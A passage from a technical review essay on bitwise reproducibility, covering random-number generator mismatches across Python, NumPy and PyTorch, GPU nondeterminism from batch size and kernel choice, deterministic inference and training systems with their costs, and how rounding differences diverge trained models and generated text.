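| Philox: PyTorch | – | No | No |

Counting fractions (random numbers between 0 and 1) and integers separately for NumPy's Mersenne Twister gives 11 combinations. Five matched the reference once they had the same state, and nine did after correction, meaning changes that users can make in their own programs.

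Python did not reproduce the reference run's fractions from the same seed, even though it uses the inventors' own code. That code has two ways to turn a seed into a state, and Python's *_randommodule.c* shows that Python uses the one meant for longer seeds, so the reference run must have used the other. NumPy's new interface expands seeds by its own method, but it also has an undocumented function that restores the original method.

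PyTorch gave the same numbers after seeding with 42 as after loading the reference state. This suggests that its seeding was fine and that the difference arose later, when it turned the generator's 32-bit words into the numbers the user asked for. The first four reference words are 1608637542, 3421126067, 4083286876 and 787846414. When Bertrand and colleagues asked PyTorch for integers below $2^{32}$, it returned the second word, the fourth, and every other word after that. The simplest explanation is that PyTorch joins two words into a 64-bit number and takes the remainder after dividing by $2^{32}$, which leaves only the second word. The team recovered the full stream by asking for 64-bit integers and splitting each one in two. TensorFlow's Philox also used two words per integer but returned the first of each pair, and the same correction worked.

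NumPy's Philox adds one to the counter before producing any output, so it starts with the block of words that should come second. Once the team allowed for this, all three test cases matched.

### Why PyTorch could not be made to match

For fractions, PyTorch uses a different part of each word. The reference program in effect divides the first word, 1608637542, by $2^{32}$ and gets 0.37454. (It takes some extra digits from the next word.) PyTorch keeps only the last 24 of the word's 32 bits, which gives 14802022, and divides by $2^{24}$ to get 0.88227. The eight bits that it drops are the ones that largely determine the first two decimal places of the reference value, so nobody can work back from 0.88227 to 0.37454. Bertrand and colleagues could get the right fractions only by building them from the corrected integers, without using PyTorch's own function. (They describe PyTorch as keeping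 23 bits, but that would give 0.38227. The value they print needs 24.)

They consider this an intrinsic flaw that requires a complete rewrite of the function, because PyTorch produces 24-bit fractions instead of the 32-bit ones they expected. But PyTorch defaults to single precision, a 32-bit format with only 24 significant bits. Dividing a 24-bit integer by $2^{24}$ gives evenly spaced values that the format can store exactly. Dividing a full 32-bit word by $2^{32}$ would require rounding, and the largest words would round up to 1, which is outside the specified range. PyTorch's method cannot match the reference, but it seems a sensible way to generate single-precision numbers.

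PyTorch's Philox is harder to reconcile with the reference output. Users can set only half of the counter because PyTorch reserves the other half to distinguish its threads, so the team could load only the all-zero test state. PyTorch also gives each requested number its own thread with its own counter value, and each thread returns only one of the four words it generates. Of the four numbers the team printed, only the first appeared in the reference block, as the second word.

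Bertrand and colleagues ask why users see only the second word. The rule that explains PyTorch's Mersenne Twister integers would explain this too, because a 64-bit number made from the first two words leaves the second as its remainder. If so, requesting 64-bit integers should also recover the first word, though half the counter would still be inaccessible. The team suggests requesting one number at a time instead, but the results they print for this method are the same four numbers as before, and their final table still lists PyTorch's Philox as not matching.

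These mismatches matter to someone who translates a program from one library to another and wants to check the translation by comparing outputs exactly. They don't prevent anyone from rerunning a PyTorch program in the same version of PyTorch. The translator can often avoid the problem by drawing the random numbers once, saving them to a file and loading the file in both programs. This is impractical for simulations that use billions of numbers, as Antunes and Hill point out, but it works well enough for a network's starting weights.

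### Is Python's randint wrong?

Python's integers did not match, although its fractions did. The team generated the integers with randint(0, 4294967295), which should return any whole number from 0 to 4294967295 with equal probability. Bertrand and colleagues say the source code has a "fundamental flaw", an implementation error that adds one to the upper limit. They advise users to lower the limit by one to compensate.

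The code deliberately adds one to the upper limit because randint passes its limits to randrange, which excludes its upper limit, as Python's ranges normally do. To roll a die, randint(1, 6) has to call randrange(1, 7), which returns a number from one to six. The documentation for Python's *random* module describes randint this way.

The mismatch comes from the next step. To choose among $n$ values, Python counts the binary digits in $n$, draws that many random bits, and tries again if the result is $n$ or more. For $n = 3$, which is 11 in binary, it draws two bits and rejects a 3. For $n = 4$, which is 100 in binary, it draws three bits, although two would do, and rejects half of its draws. It draws one extra bit in this way for every power of two. The team's request covers $2^{32}$ values, a number with 33 binary digits, one more than a word holds.

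Python therefore draws two words. The first supplies the lower 32 bits, and the highest bit of the second becomes the 33rd. If the second word is 2147483648 or more, that bit is 1 and the combined number is too large, so Python rejects it. Readers can follow this by hand using the reference stream.

| First word | Second word | 33rd bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1608637542 | 3421126067 | 1 | Rejected, since the number is 5903604838 |
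| 4083286876 | 787846414 | 0 | Returns 4083286876 |
| 3143890026 | 3348747335 | 1 | Rejected |
| about 2571 million | 2563451924 | 1 | Rejected |
| 670094950 | 1914837113 | 0 | Returns 670094950 |

Bertrand and colleagues list 4083286876 and 670094950 as Python's first two integers. Their tables contain the data for the check, because PyTorch's integers are the second words of these pairs and the reference fractions give the leading digits of the first words. Their figures for Python seeded with 42 follow the same rule.

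Their proposed correction works, but not for the reason they give. Lowering the limit by one leaves $2^{32} - 1$ possible values, a number that fits in 32 bits. Python then draws one word at a time and nearly always keeps it, so the output follows the reference stream. The change makes the maximum value of $2^{32} - 1$ impossible, although they say it is needed to obtain that value. Whenever the reference stream contains it, Python skips it and is one place ahead from then on. Using getrandbits(32) avoids the problem because it returns each word unchanged.

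Python's developers have known about the extra bit for years. Hammel (2019), in *_randbelow_with_getrandbits function inefficient with powers of two*, reported that calls with a power of two reject one draw on average, and proposed a patch. Raymond Hettinger, a Python developer, found that the patch slowed the shuffling of a thousand-item list from 505 to 576 microseconds. It would also have changed the numbers that existing programs get from a given seed. The developers left the code as it was. The numbers it produces are evenly distributed, because an accepted draw is equally likely to be any of the permitted values.

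An earlier version of the function multiplied a random fraction by $n$ and rounded down, which slightly favours some integers when $n$ is very large. Dickinson (2010) showed the bias using the remainders after dividing the outputs by 3, and offered a patch. Python 3.2 adopted a more even method, which changed the integers that a given seed produced. When a user later reported that an old seed no longer gave the same integers, Hettinger (2017) closed the report, *random.seed version=1 behavior*, as "not a bug" because Python guarantees only the seeding and the output of random().

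A mismatch with a reference stream can therefore have causes other than an error in the generator. In most of the cases that Bertrand and colleagues examined, they could recover the reference words with a small change to their own program, which means that the library had computed the right words but had started the generator or packaged the output differently. Their experiment supports the practical conclusion that even a full saved state isn't enough to reproduce a stream in another library. It gives much less support to the claim that the libraries are faulty.

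Matching the old stream does not guarantee correctness either. When NumPy's developers froze the old interface, Kern (2018) said in *Proposal to accept NEP 19* that they would leave a bug in place if fixing it would change the numbers.

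## Why identical runs give different bits, and what prevention costs

Antunes and Hill want no difference between runs because classical computers are deterministic. A GPU meets that standard for a single operation. Thinking Machines, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices of random numbers on a GPU a thousand times and got the same bits every time, even though the chip was rounding and working in parallel.

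A deterministic machine is guaranteed to produce identical output only if it carries out identical instructions in the same order. The order of additions can depend on things outside the script, such as how many other people are using the same server.

### What changes the order of a sum

GPUs run *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Many of a neural network's kernels compute long sums, and a large GPU can divide that work among more than a hundred cores. How a kernel divides a sum determines which numbers it adds together first, and therefore how the total rounds.

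With *atomic additions*, the order in which numbers are added depends on timing. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and all add it to the same total. An atomic addition guarantees that every number gets counted, but the numbers are added in the order the cores finish. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists memory waits, cache contents, clock speed and heat among the factors that affect this timing. Two runs on the same chip with the same data can therefore give different totals.

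Programmers can usually avoid atomic additions with little loss of performance. They can split the 100 numbers into five groups of 20, sum the groups in parallel, and then add the five subtotals in a fixed order. The exceptions are mostly in the *backward pass*, the part of training that computes the gradients. One exception is attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to earlier ones. Thinking Machines point out that a common way of avoiding atomic additions in attention's backward pass takes 40 percent more arithmetic.

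Some libraries compare several kernels while the program runs and choose one, so the choice can change between runs. FFTW did this in Hill's electron simulation. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, note that Nvidia's neural-network library does it by default.

Other kernels use the batch size to decide how finely to cut up a sum. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, print the code of one, for attention. The GPU stores the text that a request refers back to in pages, and the kernel divides the pages into pieces for different cores to add up. To keep the GPU busy, it aims for a fixed total amount of parallel work, so each request gets fewer pieces as the batch grows. If every request has 100 pages, the code gives these numbers:

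| Requests in the batch | Pieces per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 66 | 1 |

All of these splits are valid, but they can round differently. Bao and colleagues looked at published kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 with a meaningful batch, 19 gave different bits for the same input when the batch changed. Developers normally test such kernels for speed and approximate agreement with a reference, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

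Spreading a model over several GPUs can have the same effect. In *tensor parallelism*, the GPUs each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on two GPUs and got the same bits when they repeated the run, but different bits on four GPUs. *Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a set of whole layers, so it doesn't split any sums. Cankaya ran a model this way on one, two and four GPUs and got identical outputs.

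A software update can change which kernel runs. Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and found differences of 1 to 5 percent in a language model's intermediate values. These are much larger than a single rounding error because each layer passes its differences on to the next. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the same type of GPU. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that a new driver may also change the instructions a program runs, because if the program comes without finished machine code, the driver produces that code when the program loads.

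A different model of chip can change the arithmetic as well as the order. Nvidia's GPUs have *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices. On the A100, a tensor core adds eight products at a time to a running total and cuts off the bits that don't fit. Other generations group the products differently, and software can't change the grouping inside a single instruction. GPUs also have built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya found that these could differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last binary place.

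*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes two more differences between chips. A chip can compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding or two, and compilers for different chips choose differently. Apple's GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. On ordinary processors, the software often detects the chip's features and picks a kernel to suit them, so the model's author doesn't control the order of additions (*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, 2026).

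Two chips of the same model do seem to agree. Cankaya rented A100s from two cloud companies and got identical outputs.

### One question asked a thousand times

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program randomly draws one using these probabilities. At *temperature zero*, the program always takes the most probable token, so the choice is no longer random.

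In September 2025, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With 1,000 tokens generated each time, the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

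Thinking Machines attribute such variation in *inference*, which means running a finished model, mainly to changes in batch size. The usual explanation is that floating-point numbers round and parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. But inference needs only the *forward pass*, the computation from input to output, which typically contains no atomic additions. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same bits. Users can't control the batches, because their size depends on how many other people's requests arrive at about the same time.

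Thinking Machines isolated the effect in a short test by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of 2,048. The results should have been equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669, on outputs of up to about 1.7 million. The test exaggerates the effect because it adds huge positive and negative products that largely cancel. The discrepancy is the same each time the script runs, whereas one caused by thread timing would vary.

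The identical texts after the fix support this diagnosis but don't prove it, since the new kernels could also have removed some other source of variation. It would be better evidence if ordinary kernels gave identical results whenever the batch stayed the same.

### Fixing the conditions instead of the kernels

Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied that evidence in June 2026. The tests used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models, with no deterministic settings switched on. Repeated runs gave identical bits once four things were the same:

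- the model of GPU
- the versions of all the software
- the number format of the weights, and the kernel that reads it
- the number of GPUs sharing each sum

The batch size had to match too. Adding other inputs to the batch generally changed the first input's output, but the content of those inputs never made a difference. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave the same bits. When the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size had no effect, apparently because the library uses the same kernels for all sufficiently large matrices.

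The exceptions were some models with integer-quantised weights. *Quantisation* stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, in this case as small whole numbers that a kernel converts back before use. Cankaya ran Qwen3-8B in one such format, GPTQ, and got identical results with a conversion kernel called Marlin. With Marlin switched off, vLLM fell back on another kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions, and repeated runs differed. The differences therefore came from the kernel, not from quantisation itself.

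Cankaya also wrote an emulator that predicts, on an ordinary processor, the bits a GPU will produce. For one attention block of a small language model with 4,000 tokens of input, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also matched the language model's other main type of block on four Nvidia GPU models. This strongly supports the premise that the machine is deterministic, because it means that known rules account for every rounding. But the tests covered only inference on Nvidia chips, and Cankaya notes that training can introduce atomic additions at several points.

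An operator can make an inference result repeatable by recording the hardware and software versions, along with the batch size each time the model runs. This hardly slows the server. But it doesn't help an ordinary customer, who can't see the batch size or ask the company to recreate it.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A *batch-invariant* kernel adds up each input's numbers in the same order no matter how many other inputs are in the batch. In a typical language model, Thinking Machines had to change only three operations, because the others handle each number separately and involve no sums.

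*Normalisation* rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, which requires summing their squares. The simplest approach gives each core a whole list, and it works equally well for 200 lists or 2,000 because each sum stays on one core. When there are fewer lists than cores, a standard kernel may split the lists to use every core. The batch-invariant kernel instead leaves some cores idle, which wastes little time because a small batch finishes quickly.

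For *matrix multiplication*, the kernel divides the output into tiles, one per core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy every core of a large GPU. Standard libraries then also split individual sums across cores, or switch to a tensor-core instruction designed for smaller blocks. Thinking Machines uses one configuration for all sizes, and its kernel is about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's library.

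*Attention* is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens in a text. A single long conversation can contain so many that the kernel has to split the sum to finish in reasonable time. The usual method splits it into as many equal pieces as will keep the GPU busy, such as four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. Thinking Machines fix the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The split then depends on the length of the text, not the load.

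The way a kernel handles the boundary between old and new tokens can also change the bits. Servers keep the results for earlier tokens in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it uses five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 tokens as one sequence, it uses four. Thinking Machines therefore put the new tokens into the cache before the attention kernel runs.

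The developers of SGLang, another program for serving language models, also had to fix how it splits long prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk. The first chunk fits all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so the length of the first prompt determines where the second is cut. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of the fixed piece size. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for later.

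### The cost of serving identical answers

Thinking Machines measured how much deterministic inference slowed vLLM on one GPU, using 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard version took 26 seconds, and their first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

SGLang's deterministic mode was 34.35 percent slower than its normal mode on average. LMSYS calculated this average from six tests with two attention libraries, in which the slowdown ranged from 24 to 46 percent. The average excludes a third library, with which the slowdown was 45 to 55 percent. In separate tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one.

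LMSYS timed a fairly small model on one GPU, and its average is a poor guide to larger systems. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang's deterministic mode with bigger models on four GPUs and measured between 1.59 and 6.34 times the standard latency per token, depending on the load. Some of the largest increases came from overloaded servers, where the queue of requests kept growing. With a small model on a single GPU, latency rose by 39 to 49 percent, much closer to LMSYS's figure.

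Xin and colleagues think existing deterministic modes are slow because they keep only one conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and the bits change only because the serving program switches between kernels, or between their settings, as the batch changes. Their system, DETENT, analyses the code that makes this choice and looks for the smallest set of values that, if fixed, would make the choice independent of the batch. It had to fix six values for one model and nine for another. DETENT tunes those values for the traffic the operator expects before the server goes live.

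DETENT's latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency, averaged over the loads in each kind of traffic. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard. Xin and colleagues ran 26 checks, most of which changed the other requests, the position in the batch or the use of the cache. DETENT passed them all, while standard SGLang failed nine with one model and five with the other.

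DETENT's speed depends on a good forecast of the traffic. In the worst case, settings tuned for chats took 4.17 times as long on lengthy documents as settings tuned for those documents. Operators can't freely retune DETENT, because new settings may change the bits. It guarantees identical output only for one model, one deployment and one group of settings.

LLM-42, an earlier system, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them with a fixed order of additions, and goes back if a token differs. Operators can limit this check to some requests. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to their version of SGLang and tested it on one GPU. When every request had to be deterministic, its median response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times DETENT's. When only 2 percent of requests had to be, it was still 16 to 20 percent slower than DETENT. In offline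 processing of long documents, LLM-42 processed slightly more text per second than DETENT when at most a fifth of the requests had to be deterministic.

Those comparisons come from a competitor. Xin and colleagues did check their adaptation against the official version, and response times matched to within 1.1 percent. A planned check of its offline speed failed by 44 percent. They blamed how they had defined the check and replaced it after seeing the data, so the offline comparison deserves less trust.

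The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made the software for its V4 models batch-invariant. It uses two attention kernels for generating text (DeepSeek, 2026). One keeps each sequence on a single core, which is efficient while there are enough sequences to fill the GPU. The other spreads a sequence over several cores to speed up the last, partly filled round of work. Both kernels add numbers in the same order, so switching between them doesn't change the bits. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own and stopped splitting sums in most matrix multiplications. It describes the total overhead as minimal but gives no figure.

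### Repeating a training run

Training needs further measures because of the backward pass. PyTorch and similar frameworks have deterministic modes that use kernels with a fixed order of additions where such kernels exist. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) summarises PyTorch's guidance, according to which careful seeding and these settings can make training repeatable on one platform and one release. They don't generally give the same bits on a CPU and a GPU.

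Making a run repeatable usually takes more than one setting. To repeat a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, LMSYS had to go back to an older attention library and turn on deterministic modes in both PyTorch and Megatron, Nvidia's training framework. They also had to make the GPUs use one fixed method to combine their sums, and change settings in two other libraries. Two independent runs then produced identical training curves. Whether an operation's results vary can also depend on how a program calls it. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) identified input parameters that triggered run-to-run variation in PyTorch.

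In 2022, Chen and colleagues recorded the randomness in training instead of setting seeds. A program without a fixed seed asks the operating system for random bytes to start its random-number generators. The researchers intercepted these requests, saved the bytes during one training run and supplied them again during the next. The saved file was only 13 kilobytes for each of six image-recognition models. Atomic additions could still make the runs differ, so the researchers replaced them with deterministic versions from Nvidia.

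All six models then gave the same predictions in both runs, though a commercial Huawei model that forecasts energy use needed an experimental patch for one more function. The test compared predictions and training records instead of the weights' bits, so it was slightly weaker than a test of bitwise repeatability. Training took 24 to 114 percent longer, and the largest network's training time rose from about 7 hours to 15. The deterministic replacements caused the slowdown, while recording and replaying the random bytes added no significant time.

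The overhead of deterministic training has since fallen considerably, at least in some systems. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of 2 percent for Megatron's deterministic mode in 2026. DeepSeek gives each core its own place to accumulate gradients in the attention backward pass, then adds the results in a fixed order. Neither approach is meant to produce the same bits on another make of chip.

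### Identical bits on different hardware

Chips that round differently can produce different results even when they add numbers in the same order. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) therefore combines a fixed order with *correct rounding*, which requires each operation to return the representable number closest to the exact answer. With a rule for ties, only one number qualifies, so machines that follow the same rules get the same result. RepDL covers training and inference, but Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as unreported.

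Donaghy and colleagues applied similar ideas to the whole training run of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that they trained on 48 Nvidia GPUs. Anyone can replay a training step on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple GPU and check that the bits match. Their software fixes the order of every sum and always rounds after each multiplication and again after each addition. It also turns tiny numbers into zero on every chip, because Apple's GPUs do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the stream, and the training data follow the same sequence however many GPUs share the work.

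This made training 5.2 times slower than standard PyTorch on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times slower on eight. These figures understate the slowdown from making runs bit-identical, because OPEN-1B used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of its work while the PyTorch version used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, the repeatable version was 12.2 times slower on eight GPUs.

CertiSum, the system that Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids much of this cost by eliminating the rounding inside sums. It works with a 4-bit number format in which each value is one of a few small numbers, such as 0.5, 3 or 6, multiplied by a power of two. Within a given sum, all the products are whole multiples of some common unit. GPUs usually add them in single precision, which can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$ exactly. If the products are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in that common unit and

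$$|p_1| + |p_2| + \dots + |p_n| < 2^{24},$$

then no partial sum can exceed the limit, whatever the order. Nothing gets rounded along the way, so every order gives the same total. (CertiSum also checks that the numbers are not too large or too small for the format.)

In a test on web text, 99.2 percent of the matrix-multiplication outputs needed no more than 24 bits. CertiSum estimates the bound with little computation, using statistics it collects while converting numbers to the 4-bit format. When it can't confirm that a fast result is exact, it recomputes the result with a slower, exact method. It uses the exact method from the start for attention and for nearly all the weight-gradient sums, because the check would rarely succeed there.

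Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, with one GPU or four, and got identical bits throughout. With the manufacturers' standard software, the two makes of GPU gave different results from the first step. On AMD hardware, the researchers could change the number of GPUs partway through a run without affecting the result. For larger inputs, CertiSum made a training step take 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than in the same 4-bit training without exact sums. Training with CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, or up to 1.24 times faster, because 4-bit arithmetic takes much less time.

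No method keeps the bits the same under every change of hardware and software. The overheads in the table are measured against different baselines, so they show only roughly which methods have high overhead.

| Method | What can vary | What has to stay fixed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the batch size, as Cankaya proposes | Thread timing, if no kernel uses atomic additions | GPU model, software, weights, division among GPUs, batch size | Almost none |
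| Megatron's deterministic mode | Thread timing | Hardware, software, number of GPUs, batch size | 2% |
| Recording and patching, by Chen and colleagues | Thread timing | Hardware, software, saved random bytes | 24–114% longer training |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Batch | Hardware, software, number of GPUs | 34% on average, on one GPU |
| LLM-42 | Batch, for chosen requests | Hardware, software | Up to 5.1 times DETENT's response time |
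| DETENT | Batch | Hardware, software, number of GPUs, tuned settings | 4–17% |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Batch and thread timing | Hardware, software | "Minimal", with no figure |
| RepDL | Type of machine | RepDL's own operations | Not reported |
| OPEN-1B's software | Type of processor | Its own operations, original order of sums | 5.2–6.8 times the training time |
| CertiSum | GPU maker, number of GPUs, batch | 4-bit format, CertiSum's own operations | 11.8–60.5% |

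CertiSum comes closest to covering every change, but so far only for one number format, on two GPU models and over short runs. Both machines must also use CertiSum's versions of the main operations, so researchers who want identical bits on different hardware have to plan for it before the original run. For inference, Cankaya's emulator partly removes this need. It can reproduce the bits of an Nvidia GPU that the researcher no longer has, if someone has worked out how that chip and its kernels add numbers.

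## How rounding differences turn into different models and scores

When two runs add the same numbers in a different order, the first difference between them is usually in the last bits of a sum. In some programs the difference stays that small, but in neural-network training and long text generation it often grows until the two runs produce clearly different output.

### Growth during training

Suppose two runs process the same batches, but one weight differs between them by a small amount $\delta_t$ after $t$ updates. Each run moves the weight against its own gradient $g$, so after the next update the difference is

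$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,[\,g(w_t + \delta_t) - g(w_t)\,] \approx (1 - \eta h_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $h_t$ is the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. At the bottom of a valley in the error, the curvature is positive, and with a suitable step size the difference shrinks at every update. On a ridge between two valleys, the curvature is negative and the difference grows.

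A toy example with one weight shows both cases. The error is $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which is zero at $w = 1$ and at $w = -1$, and the step size is 0.1. A run that starts at 0.0000001 is very close to 1 after about 200 updates, and a run that starts at −0.0000001 is very close to −1. The two models have opposite weights and the same error. Runs that start at 0.5 and 0.5000002 both go to 1, so the difference between them shrinks toward zero.

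### Sixteen runs from one seed

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, measured how much real training runs differ. They trained six image-recognition networks on one machine, in groups of 16 runs with identical data, code, settings and library versions. They let the random draws vary in some groups and fixed every seed in others. Across 11 combinations of library versions and a few tests of other frameworks, they completed 2,304 runs, which took more than six months of GPU time. The table gives the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst runs in a group of 16.

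| Network | Number of weights | Seeds free | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The 90.4 comes from four LeNet5 runs that barely learned anything. Fixing the seeds removed most of the variation in the small networks but made no statistically significant difference in the three larger ones.

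The fixed-seed runs of WRN-28-10 scored between 77.3% and 80.2% on 2,500 test images, a difference of about 72 correctly classified images. That was the largest gap among the 11 library combinations. The average gap for this network was a little over 2 points, and the smallest was 1.6. Training time also varied, with one ResNet56 run reaching its best version after 2,986 seconds and another with the same seed after 7,324.

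Few developers surveyed expected this. In February 2020, Pham and colleagues emailed 19,333 contributors to deep-learning projects on GitHub and received 901 valid answers, a response rate of about 5%. Of these, 63.4% did not expect runs with the same seed to differ, and 20.4% were unsure. Only 10.4% expected a gap of 2 points or more. The team also sampled 454 papers from recent conferences. Of the 225 that trained and evaluated deep-learning systems, only 19.5% used several identical runs to measure the variation. Both the survey and the paper count describe the field in 2020.

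Rounding may not explain the whole spread. Pham and colleagues point out that parallel data loading can change the order of the training examples even when the seed is fixed, so the order may have differed between some of their runs.

### One changed bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) made training deterministic, then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The network was a 14-layer ResNet that sorts small images from the standard dataset CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

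After one pass through the data, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of the 500 passes, it had shrunk to 0.12 points, with both networks at about 90%.

Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks that differed only by a one-bit change, and 100 for each of several other sources of variation.

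| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in Nvidia's neural-network library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Every source together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Changing a single bit caused nearly as much variation as redrawing everything. The same held for a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, although that test had only 20 runs per setting. The relative effect was smaller on the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, where networks that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of images, against 0.56% when everything varied. In the image generators of Dufour and colleagues, rounding alone produced about a ninth of the full spread in scores.

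The one-bit change did not alter any test predictions in linear models, which have no hidden layers. Their error has a single valley, so the altered runs stayed close to the original throughout. Adding one hidden layer made the results vary again, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

### When a difference stops mattering

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked at how the effect depends on timing. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 deterministically, made two copies of it partway through, nudged the weights of one copy, and finished training both with identical batches and random draws. To find out whether the copies had ended up in different valleys, they moved in a straight line from one set of final weights, $w$, to the other, $w'$, and measured how far the error $L$ rose along the way:

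$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[L(\alpha w + (1-\alpha)w') - \alpha L(w) - (1-\alpha)L(w')\right]$$

A barrier of zero suggests that both copies are in the same valley. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a large barrier. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the size of the starting weights produced any barrier.

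Two networks can also compute the same function with their units in a different order, which would create a barrier between equivalent models. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other, and the barriers stayed just as high, so the copies probably computed different functions. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, which it would have done if the factor in the equation for $\delta_{t+1}$ had stayed constant and above one.

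Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and still got nearly the full variation in accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about timing, because fresh differences entered their runs at every later update, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one nudge and then kept everything the same. Two networks in the same valley can also disagree about individual images, so accuracy can vary without any barrier between them.

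*Fine-tuning*, or training an already trained model further on a new task, was generally far more stable than training from scratch. But longer training before fine-tuning did not always increase stability. On two of five language tasks, the fully trained version of the language model BERT had higher barriers after fine-tuning than versions saved earlier in its training.

### One changed token

A language model's weights don't change while it generates text, so rounding differences spread through the text instead. Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next. A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen, which can happen when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. Every later token then continues a different text. The answers about Richard Feynman in Thinking Machines' test diverged this way at the 103rd token.

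In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report such a near-tie. On one setup, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Shifts that large are possible because models commonly run in *bfloat16* (bf16), a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. Just above 1, its numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough that adding it to 1 gives 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is rounded away. In the 32-bit format (fp32), both orders give the same total for these numbers.

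Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on five mathematics and programming tests. They set the temperature to zero and tried all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

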